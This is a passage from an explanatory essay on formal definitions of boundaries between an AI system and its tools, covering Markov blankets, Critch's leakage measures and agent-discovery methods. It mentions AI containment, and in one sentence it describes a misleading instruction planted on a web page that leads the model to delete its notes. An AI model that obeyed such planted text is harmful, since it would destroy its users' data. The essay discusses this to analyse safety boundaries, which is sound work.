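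In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) examined how often the statistical condition holds in linear systems with noise, a class that includes all three of these small examples. They concentrated on systems out of equilibrium and found that, even in this simple class, the blanket condition and the theory's other requirements hold only for a narrow range of parameters. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) apply this to biology in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues. They argue that living things are out of equilibrium and constantly exchange influences with their surroundings, which couples the two so thoroughly that blankets are "highly unusual and restricted to particular cases".

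Friston's group has accepted part of this criticism. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr acknowledged some of the differences that Biehl and his co-authors found, and set out more detailed conditions in a 2021 paper. The independence now holds at a single moment of a system in a steady state, and further assumptions connect it to how the parts influence each other. This makes the definition more consistent but does not widen the range of systems that satisfy it.

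Aguilera's group also objected that the theory describes averages over many possible histories and therefore reveals little about what a particular agent does. Bruineberg and colleagues mention possible counterarguments by Da Costa, Parr and others. This dispute is about whether the inside of a blanket makes inferences about the outside, and has less bearing on where the blanket lies.

In the first set of equations for the example system, w and m share only about a thousandth of a bit of information beyond the present message, so an engineer might reasonably ignore it. In the earlier case of the remembered total, the same kind of failure came to three bits. Conditioning on the whole history of messages removes it in both cases. The result of Aguilera's group therefore counts heavily against a blanket at a single moment, as a cell membrane was supposed to be, but hardly at all against the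 full message log.

### What realism would settle in the example system

Realism about Markov blankets is easier to defend for software than for cells. Biologists have to infer a cell's graph from data, while an engineer can read the arrows between M and its tools from the code that connects them. The engineer still has to choose whether to describe the traffic as messages, packets or voltages, but doesn't need a theory of the mind to check that the calculator has no direct connection to the page.

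Under realism, a claim about a boundary could also be wrong, which would help anyone who wants to contain an AI system. If a company says that only M links the notes to the page, but both files sit on the faulty disk, the claim is false even if the company finds it useful.

Realism can't reduce the number of blankets. If the independence relations are real, then on sound hardware all four blankets are real, and a blanket with the notes inside it is no more real than one with the notes outside.

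One commentator on the article argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agenthood to give a single boundary, and that relying on auxiliary assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to suspect instrumentalism. This is a fair point about organisms, since a liver cell is part of a liver and of an animal, and biologists have good reasons to study all three. Biology might also strongly support a particular assumption, such as that an agent must maintain itself. But someone who wants the notes inside and the calculator outside needs an assumption that treats those two differently, and would have to justify it on other grounds, because the blankets allow either arrangement.

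## Boundaries in alignment research and how leakage across them is measured

A Markov blanket either holds or fails. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a version that can hold to a degree, and he measures the influence that leaks across it in bits. His definition also requires the system inside to keep itself going, and a condition of that kind might distinguish the notes from the calculator. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) presents the definition and is part of a series on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish.

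### What Critch wanted a boundary for

Critch wanted AI systems to respect the boundaries of people, institutions and humanity as a whole, and finding where an AI system ends was not his main aim. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

The series began with bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually predict a deal partly from what each side would get if the talks failed. This fallback is fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. For example, going home is a fallback only for someone who can keep the other side out. Critch suggested that boundaries provide this protection and that a theory of bargaining therefore needs them.

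Part 3a lists eight problems in AI alignment that a good definition of a boundary might help with. One is containment, which means confining an AI system so that it affects the world only through particular channels. Here the boundary does go around the AI. Another is that people's preferences change over time, which makes it unclear what an AI system should be aligned with.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but neither cell violates the other's if each opened its membrane through its own decision process and the exchange left that process working.

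### The definition, step by step

The definition starts from a complete description of the world, with no detail left out. The world changes in discrete steps and is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for its next state depend only on the present one. Someone then divides the state into four parts that together cover everything exactly once:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control.
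- P, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

If we draw a line around M alone, V is M's internal state, A is the messages M sends, P is the messages it receives, and E includes all three tools. Critch acknowledges that these resemble Friston's four groups, but he built the mathematics from Pearl's causal graphs because he found it hard to tell what Friston meant by a "decision" or an "action". He also rejects the idea that living things minimise surprise. He thinks they more often settle for what is good enough, and that they exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

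With a perfect boundary, the environment could affect the inside only by way of P, and the inside could affect the environment only by way of A. Two quantities measure how far a real boundary falls short. With a prime for the value at the next step, they are

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next internal state and next action, beyond what V, A and P already provide. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure in the other direction, from the system to the environment. Each formula gives a value for one step, and an aggregation function, such as the average or the maximum, combines the values across steps.

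These conditions concern what happens one step ahead, so they avoid the earlier problem with old memories. When M and the page both held an old total, the three bits they shared counted against a blanket defined at a single moment. Those bits don't count as infiltration, because someone who knows M's whole state already knows the total, and reading the page doesn't help them predict what M will do next.

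But each formula uses only one side's next state, so they can miss a shock that hits both sides at once. Suppose that at each step the faulty disk randomly damages both N and W or neither. Nothing in the present state predicts the damage, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero for a boundary between the two files. The score that Rosas and colleagues proposed would be one bit, because it compares the two sides' next states directly.

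The next part of the definition is a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′ without using E. It could be a neural network, or a procedure that picks any action that seems good enough. Critch judges the rule by how well it predicts what the system does, not by whether its decisions are good. One measure of error he suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities.

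Critch points out that a rule can be perfect only if infiltration is zero. With this measure of error the connection is closer still. At any given step,

error of a rule = infiltration + its divergence from the best rule that ignores E.

The last term is zero for the best rule, so infiltration is the smallest error that any decision rule can achieve.

Finally, the system has to perpetuate itself, meaning that its decisions must not make the rule inaccurate later. A cell that digested its own membrane would fail this condition. A matching rule for the surroundings predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E. If that rule also stays accurate, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to survive in it.

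### An outside program that edits the notes

Suppose N holds a single bit and counts as inside. At each step, a program elsewhere on the server has a 0.1 probability of overwriting N with a bit of its own, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of everything else. Otherwise N stays the same.

Someone who knows N but not the program's bit will expect N to change only if the program writes and its bit is different, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The binary entropy

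h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

gives the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. Here it is h(0.05), or about 0.286 bits. Someone who also knows the program's bit can be sure that nothing will change if the two bits agree. If they differ, the uncertainty is h(0.1). On average this person's uncertainty is ½h(0.1), or about 0.234 bits. Infiltration is the difference between the two:

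h(0.05) − ½h(0.1) ≈ 0.052 bits per step.

If the program overwrites N at every step, N's next value comes entirely from outside, and infiltration is h(0.5) − ½h(1) = 1 bit.

Moving the notes N outside the boundary removes the leak, because what the program writes can then reach M only through the messages M receives from N. The program is therefore a reason against any boundary that includes the notes.

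Without the program, N exchanges messages only with M, and we can't use leakage to decide which side of the boundary N belongs on. The four boundaries that all passed as Markov blankets also have zero infiltration and zero exfiltration, because everything that crosses them travels in the messages.

| Inside | Infiltration per step, notes unshared | Infiltration per step, program edits the notes |
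|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 |
| M and N | 0 | 0.052 bits |
| M and C | 0 | 0 |
| M, N and C | 0 | 0.052 bits |

Leakage therefore rules out some edges when something interferes with the notes, but even then it leaves two of them tied.

The 0.052 bits also depend on which part of the system N belongs to. If N is part of the passive boundary, where outside influence is supposed to arrive, the program's edits don't count as infiltration, and the measure falls to zero. The definition rules this out as long as M controls the notes more than the program does. But Scott Garrabrant, who works on mathematical models of agency, doubted in a comment on the post that every feature can be assigned this way, since both sides might control some features, or neither. Critch suggested using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This would give an answer, but if N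 is a boundary feature and the program rewrites it more and more often, N would at some point switch from the active boundary to the passive one. The measured leak would then vanish just as the program began to control N more than M does.

### Whether decisions or survival can break the tie

Since infiltration is the smallest error a decision rule can achieve, each of the four lines around the unshared notes has a rule that predicts as well as the full state of the world would. A rule for M alone describes how M responds to the text it receives, and a rule for M and N together describes what the pair does over many runs. If only small or simple rules were allowed, one line might have less infiltration than the others, but Critch leaves the class of rules open, so somebody would have to set that limit.

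Critch's self-perpetuation condition seems more promising because M depends on its notes for continuity, but it only requires that the system's choices not spoil the rule. M meets it unless it damages itself, and M and N meet it together unless M wrecks the file. The calculator also meets it by itself, since nothing it does will stop it from calculating.

A stricter version would require the system's choices to help maintain it. Suppose M backs up its notes and restores them after any damage, but does nothing to maintain the calculator. The stricter condition would then favour a line with the notes inside and the calculator outside, as a defender of Otto's notebook might want. But M also corrects the page whenever the total is wrong, so the page might have to come inside as well. Infiltration would count against including the page if visitors can edit it directly, but not if only M can. One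 could reply that M maintains the notes as part of its decision-making and maintains the page only as a result of it. This distinction is reasonable, but it assumes we already know which parts make the decisions.

### How objective the measurement is

Critch argues that boundaries have a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning". People who want different things can still agree on mutual information and causation, so he expects them to agree more easily on a norm of respecting boundaries than on one of respecting someone's particular preferences. He labels this expectation speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it.

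The claim holds in one important respect, because two people who agree on the four parts, the possible histories and the aggregation function will calculate the same infiltration, whatever they hope to find. A company that wants its notes file to be secure would still get 0.052 bits from the same inputs.

The inputs leave more room for disagreement. The figure of 0.052 bits is correct only if nothing in the present state shows whether the program is about to write. If that decision is already in the program's memory, someone who can read the memory can predict the next value of N exactly, and infiltration rises to h(0.05), or 0.286 bits. Critch's world state contains every detail, so the larger figure would be correct, and an engineer who recorded only the program's bit would report less than a fifth of it.

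The choice of aggregation function can matter even more. If the program takes over N completely in one step out of a thousand, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step and the maximum is 1 bit. The definition allows either the average or the maximum, and it sets no threshold for how much leakage an approximate boundary can have.

A more serious problem is that both formulas require a probability distribution over histories of the world. Suppose the program overwrites N with a 1 at every step. It controls N completely, but infiltration is zero because a bit that never varies can't carry information. Infiltration becomes positive if the distribution includes histories in which the program writes a 0 or doesn't run. The measure would also miss an attacker who plants the same instruction every time, unless someone included histories without the attack.

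Leakage is also a poor guide when too little happens in the world. In Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, a glider crossing an empty world moves so predictably that many ways of dividing up the world will have almost no leakage, and most of them have nothing to do with the glider. Histories in which the glider runs into obstacles would help separate the good divisions from the accidental ones, but someone has to choose the obstacles.

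Nobody knows the real world's distribution, even if, as Critch could argue, its one set of laws and one starting point fix it. A simulation such as Lenia has no privileged starting point. It seems better to base the histories on mechanisms that really operate in the system, or to intervene by setting the program's bit to 0 and observing what happens to N. Intervention would detect the program that always writes a 1, which the measure of infiltration missed.

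### Frames and boundaries

Critch describes his formalism as similar to a Cartesian frame extended over time. Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 as a way to describe an agent without first giving it a location. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that maps each combination to the resulting world. It can be drawn as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environments as columns, and the resulting world in each cell.

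Suppose the example system has just three bits: m is M's output, n is in the notes and w is on the page. There are eight possible worlds. If the agent is M, the table has two rows and four columns. If the agent is M and N together, it has four rows and two columns. Both tables contain the same eight worlds, so the list of worlds gives no reason to choose one boundary over the other.

Some frames don't correspond to any boundary drawn around parts of the system. For example, the rows could represent whether m and n agree, and the columns the values of m and w. These facts also determine the world, since anyone who knows m and whether n agrees with it can work out n. But "whether m and n agree" is not located in either the model or the notes.

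For this reason, Garrabrant wanted to keep "frame" for factoring, which splits the possibilities into independent choices, and "boundary" for subdividing physical space. Critch agrees with the distinction but says his own four parts needn't correspond to distinct regions of space. Part 3a therefore allows divisions that nobody would recognise as a line between a model and its tools. The table lists only the four that follow the system's parts.

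### What later work added

Chris Lakin, who organised much of the later work, turned the definition into a proposed safety rule. Lakin (2023) defines a boundary violation in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. People already try to limit such leaks, for example by strengthening their immunity to viruses. One commenter objected that the line between a person and the environment is subjective and that people should draw it to suit human values. Lakin doubted that the line was straightforwardly subjective.

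Another commenter on Lakin's post thought that closing the side channels wouldn't help much, because an attacker could still get in through the ordinary ones. In the example system, if someone puts a misleading instruction on the web page and M reads it, the instruction arrives through the passive boundary, so infiltration is zero even if M then deletes all its notes. Only the condition on self-perpetuation could reflect the harm.

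Two workshops followed in 2024. The first was held in Austin in February, and Lakin invited people who knew about computer security, active inference (Friston's account of how organisms act) or the channels between biological cells (*Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, 2023). Shortly before the workshop, Lakin interviewed David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who was developing a safety plan with about £50 million from the British government. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024), Dalrymple says he wants to use boundaries to formalise rules against harming people or disrespecting their autonomy.

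Dalrymple credits Critch with the mathematics but finds two problems with it. First, it uses a single clock to time every step for the whole world, which he calls "clearly inadequate". He would prefer an ordering that records only which events can influence which others. Garrabrant hoped to remove time from the definition altogether. Second, it doesn't account for consent. A patient may want a surgeon to cut through their skin, but an overzealous AI system that protected every boundary would stop the operation. Dalrymple hoped Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would cover such cases, but he didn't yet see how to fill in the mathematical details.

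A commenter on the dialogue suggested that people may have to choose some boundaries by preference. Property rights and town borders vary with law and custom, and the commenter thought preferences also matter in deciding when a baby acquires its own boundary. In other cases, such as identifying a human being, the commenter expected a single intuitive boundary. The boundary around the notes file may be a matter of preference, like a town border, since several ways of drawing it work equally well.

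The second workshop, in April, brought in more mathematicians. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), written by one of them, describes a group that went through a talk on control theory and listed its key words and symbols. The members found that each of them had been translating the symbols into a different branch of mathematics, and that they had no shared meaning even for "system". The post proposes defining an interface first, then defining a system as something that has a given interface, with rules for joining several systems into a larger one. The group had yet to define "part of the system", which is needed to draw a line between an agent and its tools. Money left over from the workshop paid for a few small projects and trips, according to Manifund, a research funding platform.

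One contributor to *What technical topics could help with boundaries membranes* questioned whether boundaries, which some researchers prefer to call "membranes", are sharp. The contributor suspected that the real structure is "a bit more continuous", with some parts communicating much more than others. For example, a person's brain and arm exchange a lot of information, so it makes sense to group them together without a precise edge.

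Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find such groups automatically. The program starts with unlabelled measurements over time and clusters the variables that share the most information. It then tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak ε. If the test fails, it repeats the process with fewer clusters. Zarncke ran it on simulated agents that followed simple rules in a shared environment, and it quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also treated separate solar panels as one agent if they responded to the sun in the same way.

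Both results make sense statistically, but they are discouraging for separating an agent from its tools. M shares a lot of information with the notes it writes and the page it updates, so the program might well merge all three. Zarncke says that the method does not yet find agents in real-world data, and that AI systems spread over many computers may be especially hard to find.

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), an unsigned working draft, suggests choosing the level of description first. It scores each level by its effective information, the number of bits the present state provides about the next one if every present state is equally likely. Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. The effective information is about 0.81 bits. Merging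 the first three states into one raises it to 1 bit, because both remaining states then always lead to themselves.

This also avoids the problem of choosing histories, since everyone starts from the same uniform distribution. However, which distribution is uniform depends on how one lists the states, and the list may include states that never occur. At the level with the highest score, the draft looks for clusters with heavy traffic inside and light traffic across their edges. It argues that natural selection makes these clusters coincide with Markov blankets, but offers no proof or experiment. Also, natural selection did not shape M and its tools.

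Still, if M exchanges long passages with the notes N and only short sums with the calculator C, a traffic cutoff between the two volumes would put N inside the boundary and C outside. But if M reads and rewrites all of the page W at every step, W may have more traffic with M than N does, and the same cutoff would then put W inside too.

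## Agents that move, grow and swap parts

Both people and software can change tools as they work. M, for example, might load a calculator for one job and drop it before the next. Every boundary considered so far encloses the same parts for a whole run, so it can't show a tool joining or leaving. In 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets can't follow such changes.

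### A grasshopper with two possible jumps

The argument starts from a purely physical description of the world, with no agents marked. The causal graph of this world has one node for each small region of space at each moment, and a Markov blanket would be a set of these nodes.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an account of a conversation with him, gives the example of a grasshopper in this world. The grasshopper sits in the middle of three places, then jumps left or right depending on what it sees, each with probability one half. For the moment after the jump, the blanket can contain the left place, the right place, both or neither. Either place alone is empty air in half of the possible histories, both together always include some empty air, and choosing neither always misses the grasshopper. So no fixed set of nodes contains the grasshopper and nothing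 else in every history.

Whether a set of nodes is a blanket depends on the whole probability distribution, including the histories that didn't happen, so finding out which way the grasshopper jumped doesn't help. If we condition on everything that did happen, nothing is uncertain, and every set of nodes is trivially a blanket.

The argument does not apply to agents that sit still or follow a predictable route, because the inside can consist of different places at different times. But almost anything worth calling an agent reacts to what it meets. One could redraw the graph with a single node for the grasshopper, wherever it goes, and put a blanket around that node, but whoever drew the graph would already have identified the grasshopper. Similarly, the example system has had a node for M from the start, so M was identified before any blanket was drawn. If a scheduler ran M on whichever of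 two servers was free, a graph of the servers would have the same problem as the original grasshopper graph.

### Wentworth's reply and what it gives up

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski had used too narrow a notion of a blanket. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, not just a cut through a graph, and a random variable can be any function of the state of the world. The temperature at the grasshopper's surface has a value in every history, although the surface is in different places, and so do "the messages to and from whichever server is running M".

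Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed. He added that the argument had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model.

Wentworth was more reluctant to give up the argument. He thought that anyone who knows which function of the world is the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is, so the simple account is still incomplete. Demski disagreed, arguing that you can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That seems right, but the independence test doesn't define "skin", so somebody still has to do that first.

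The wider notion also has a drawback. Demski guessed that blankets without an underlying causal graph lose their causal properties, including the difference between input and output, which Critch's definition needs. The independence condition stays the same if the inside and the outside are swapped, so it can't identify which parts of the blanket carry influence inward. Rosas and colleagues make this point about Friston's blankets. Their own causal blankets recover the direction from the order of events. Whatever in M's past helps to predict the next step of its surroundings counts as action, and whatever in the surroundings' past helps to predict M's next step counts as perception. But somebody still has to specify the split between M and its surroundings, and unless the scientist observes the whole system, the method reveals only predictive relationships, which may differ from the effects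 an intervention would show.

### Patterns in place of fixed sets

Biehl had run into the same difficulty some years earlier. He required that a definition of entities not rule out anything that some agents actually do. Agents have several parts, they move from one set of variables to another, and they may do so differently in different possible histories. A fixed set of variables can't represent that variation between histories. Biehl therefore proposed looking for patterns, which are particular values of particular variables, such as "the middle cell is on at step 1 and the left cell is on at step 2". Another history can contain a pattern that occupies other cells.

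Almost any collection of values is a pattern, so we need a further criterion to decide which patterns are entities. Biehl requires every part of a pattern to make the other parts more probable. When M copies its total faithfully into both the notes and the page, a pattern such as "the notes contain 5 and the page contains 5" meets this criterion. The notes and the page then form one entity, which is not the grouping we would want for drawing a line between self and tool.

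*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines actions for such entities. An entity acts at a given moment if there is another possible history in which the surroundings are identical at that moment and an entity occupies the same variables, but the two entities differ at the next step. The action is a "value action" if only the entities' values differ, and an "extent action" if they occupy different variables. For an agent that already includes the notes, writing 5 instead of 7 is a value action, while incorporating the calculator is an extent action. This describes picking up a tool neatly, but it requires the list of entities to include M with the calculator, and Biehl and Polani leave the choice of list open.

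### How the labels come to move

Beck and Ramstead (2025) present an algorithm that finds a changing boundary from data in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They agree with critics that having a Markov blanket is too weak a test for being an object, since every element has one at every moment. Earlier work added the requirement that an object keep the same elements. Beck and Ramstead find this too strict, because it excludes a flame moving along a fuse, and too loose, because it admits any segment of the fuse. They instead apply Occam's razor, choosing the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

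The algorithm starts with measurements yᵢ(t) of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. At each moment, every element i has a label ωᵢ(t), which is Z for the inside of the object, B for its boundary or S for the environment. If there are several objects, each has its own Z and B, but all share one S.

Three hidden variables, z, b and s, summarise what the inside, the boundary and the environment are doing. Each can have several dimensions. Leaving out constants, they change according to

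s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise
b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise
z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise,

where the A's are tables of coefficients. There is no term that links s and z directly. An element's measurement depends only on the hidden variable that its label names, so an element labelled B is predicted from b alone:

yᵢ = C b + constant + noise.

An element can't switch directly between Z and S but has to spend at least one step as B, much as a molecule entering a cell passes through the membrane. Each label can also have several "roles", each with its own C, so burned and unburned fuse can both count as environment although they look different.

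The missing terms guarantee only that s and z do not directly affect each other. Beck and Ramstead make the stronger claim that s and z are independent once the whole path of b is known. This holds if each component of b is influenced by only one side, as each message in the example system is, but the fitted equations also allow a component influenced by both. Suppose s and z are independent and b′ = s + z. If b′ is 10 and s is 4, then z must be 6, so knowing b does not make s and z independent.

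Nobody tells the algorithm the labels, the hidden variables or the coefficients. It estimates them in turn, by a method called variational Bayesian expectation maximisation:

1. Holding the hidden variables fixed, it works out how probable each label is for each element at each moment, using the whole run.
2. Holding those probabilities fixed, it works out the hidden variables.
3. It adjusts the coefficients to suit both, and starts again.

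Suppose the object's variable predicts a reading of 5 for some element and the environment's predicts 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the measured value is 4. That value is e⁴, or about 55, times more likely under the label Z than under S. But if the element was clearly S one step earlier, it can't be Z yet, so the algorithm has to find the sequence of labels that best fits all the steps together.

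The procedure can give different answers from different starting points. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system, with 50 rounds per run, and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

### What it labelled as what

All four test systems were simulations. This table gives the labels for three of them. Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, has two rows because the algorithm commonly found two solutions.

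| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, commonest solution | the moving balls, on either side | balls that briefly gain speed in a collision | the nearly still balls |
| Newton's cradle, second solution | moving balls on one side | the nearly still balls | moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | the flame | front and back edges of the reaction zone | burned and unburned fuse |
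| Lorenz attractor | the point while near the left-hand loop | the point while crossing | the point while near the right-hand loop |

In Newton's cradle, an older method based only on forces always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm allowed the object to move from one side to the other. In its most common solution, the boundary contains no balls most of the time. Beck and Ramstead say the two solutions match the two ways people usually see the toy. They may be right, but the solutions still give the same system two different boundaries.

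The fuse is the most convincing case. Given the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points, the algorithm tracked a flame as it consumed the material around it, and the object it had identified disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs labelled the burned part as the object and the hot region as its boundary, but these scored lower. The flame's position was reflected mainly in the environment's variable, while the flame's own variable tracked the release of heat.

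The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system whose state is a single point that circles two loops in turn. Here the labels "object" and "environment" apply to the same point at different times, and Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as one object that changes phase. The algorithm evidently finds differences in behaviour, which need not be differences between a thing and its surroundings.

The fourth system was Particle Lenia, in which simulated particles gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm therefore labelled the membrane as a different object when it grew whip-like arms. Eight particles between the nucleus and membrane kept changing labels. An agent that grows should presumably remain the same agent, but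 here the labels keep track of an object better when its particles change than when its behaviour does.

### What the analyst still chooses

Nobody draws the final line by hand, but the analyst decides:

- which elements to measure, what to record about them and how often;
- how many objects to allow for;
- how many dimensions each hidden variable has, and how many roles each label has;
- what kind of equations to fit, in this case linear ones;
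- which of the two sides to call the object, since the equations treat them alike.

Some of these are upper limits. For the fuse, the algorithm could use up to 12 roles and typically used about seven. But the cell's five objects came from a model restricted to one role per label, to encourage objects that each occupy one region of space.

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, deliberately adds the user's purpose to this list. The extended algorithm scores a division by its fit to the data minus a penalty for each requirement it fails to meet, such as a comfortable surface temperature for a cup. Each penalty grows for as long as the failure lasts. The effect of the requirements depends on the gap between the best division and the runner-up, measured as a difference in log-probability before any requirements apply. When the gap is large, ordinary requirements don't move the boundary.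 In a simulated cup of 30 nodes with a gap of about 0.17, the same data produced a boundary of ten nodes under the requirements for an espresso cup and eight under those for a travel mug. Possati presents the simulation as an illustration, not as empirical validation.

The gap is useful because it measures how much a boundary depends on someone's purposes. If independence is the only test, the example system's four blankets tie, so any additional requirement could break the tie.

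### Whether this answers the critics

Beck and Ramstead claim to show that the framework can model objects with moving boundaries, "thereby resolving this debate in the literature empirically". Critics had said that blankets couldn't handle flames or organisms that exchange matter with their surroundings, and the fuse example is a good answer to them. The framework also meets Eisenstat's objection in its original form, because the labels are random variables and can differ between histories.

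Other critics had pointed out that a system has many blankets and that picking one takes modelling decisions. The paper mostly agrees. It says that the free energy principle can't select a blanket by itself, and uses parsimony to choose one. It also denies that the labelled objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance" and defends good labels as useful for prediction and compression. This comes close to conceding the critics' point about whether blankets belong to the world or the model.

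Awkwardly for this defence, Beck and Ramstead admit that their version "cannot be relied upon for prediction", because it treats every nonlinear effect as noise and its labels drift towards uniform probabilities when no data arrive. They expect better equations to fix this. For now, the main evidence for the labels is that they look sensible to people. That is reasonable evidence for a flame, but less so for an AI system, where people disagree about which labels are right.

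### A calculator in occasional and constant use

No one appears to have run the algorithm on a system like M and its tools, but we can infer the likely result from its equations. Suppose someone records one number per step for the activity of each part, and of some unrelated programs on the same server.

If M calls the calculator once in a hundred steps, C looks like any idle program for the other 99, so S suits it well. During the call, the algorithm can treat the burst of activity as noise or relabel C as B for one step. Encoding a label change that happens once in a hundred steps takes about 8 bits, 6.6 for the change itself and 1.4 for the steps without a change. Relabelling is therefore worthwhile if it makes the burst at least 8 bits less surprising. If b predicts the burst exactly and readings under both labels have the same normal spread, the burst must be more than about 3.3 standard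 deviations above the idle level.

That standard deviation comes from everything labelled S. If the unrelated programs are noisy, the burst doesn't stand out and C remains part of the environment. Moving those programs to another server could make C part of the boundary during calls, even though neither M nor C has changed.

A call that lasts one step can't bring C inside, because C would need a step as B on the way in and another on the way out. If somebody took ten readings during each call, C could be Z for eight of them. The time resolution of the recording would then decide whether the calculator ever belongs to the agent. (With a separate role for idle readings, C could also stay Z throughout.)

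If M calls the calculator C at every step, C's label never has to change. C's activity closely follows M's, so one hidden variable can summarise both, and parsimony favours putting C inside. But W also comes inside if M rewrites the page at every step, as it does with a cutoff on traffic.

The algorithm also uses only what happened during the run. A calculator that M could call but never does stays idle throughout, so the algorithm gives it the same label as an idle program that M cannot reach.

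## Finding agents by changing how the world responds to them

A recording shows what the parts of a system did, but not what they would have done in other circumstances, so a part that gets the right result by accident can look just like one that aims at it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to tell the two apart. The experimenter changes what a system's actions lead to, makes sure the system can find out, and watches whether it changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy under these conditions.

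A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would probably change them if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. It works as well as a purpose-built plug, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

The rock is a problem for definitions based only on actual behaviour. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if assuming a goal makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could classify the rock as an agent. They add that when a system makes only one choice between two options, assuming a goal can do little to shorten the description, because it is already about as short as it can be.

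### Variables that stand for rules

To make the experiment precise, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable X in a causal graph with a mechanism variable X̃, which represents the rule for how X responds to its causes. For the figure on the web page, the rule might be "show whatever M last sent".

An arrow from the rule X̃ to the rule D̃ means that changing the rule for X changes the rule for D. Most work on causal models assumes no such arrows exist. The law that relates altitude to air temperature, for instance, stays the same whatever else changes. Agents break this assumption because an agent's rule depends on the behavior of the things the agent affects.

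An experimenter can interfere with a variable in two ways. Suppose a mouse goes through the same maze many times and learns only from earlier rounds. If the experimenter changes a rule in every round, the mouse can adapt, and its new policy can be seen once its learning has settled. If the experimenter instead sets a variable by hand in one late round, the mouse has no warning and can't adapt. The definition relies on the first kind of interference, which the system has a chance to learn about.

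### A mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

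If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left gives 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left (q = 0.1), the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The figures also swap if p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slides the wrong way. So both the rule for the cheese and the rule for slipping have arrows into the mouse's rule.

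But the mouse wants the cheese itself, and cares about its own position only as a way to get it. Kenton and colleagues detect this difference by cutting the links between a variable and its causes. In a "structural mechanism intervention", the experimenter replaces a variable's rule with one that ignores the variable's usual causes. As before, the mouse can learn about the change.

Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese with probability 0.7 wherever the mouse ends up. Slipping no longer matters, so the mouse stops responding to changes in p. Now suppose that getting cheese again depends on where the mouse ends up, but the mouse slides right with probability 0.75 whichever way it sets off. Moving the cheese to the left then lowers the mouse's chance of getting it from 0.70 to 0.30, but neither direction is better than the other, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy.

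Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two rules "terminal" if the response persists when the changed variable no longer affects anything downstream, and disappears when the responding variable no longer affects anything.

| Rule that changes | Mouse's response with no links cut | With the changed variable cut off from what follows | With the mouse's choice cut off from what follows | Arrow into the mouse's rule |
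|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping: p from 0.75 to 0.25 | goes left | none | not needed | not terminal |
| Cheese: q from 0.9 to 0.1 | goes left | goes left, since nothing follows the cheese | none | terminal |

### From experiments to a list of agents

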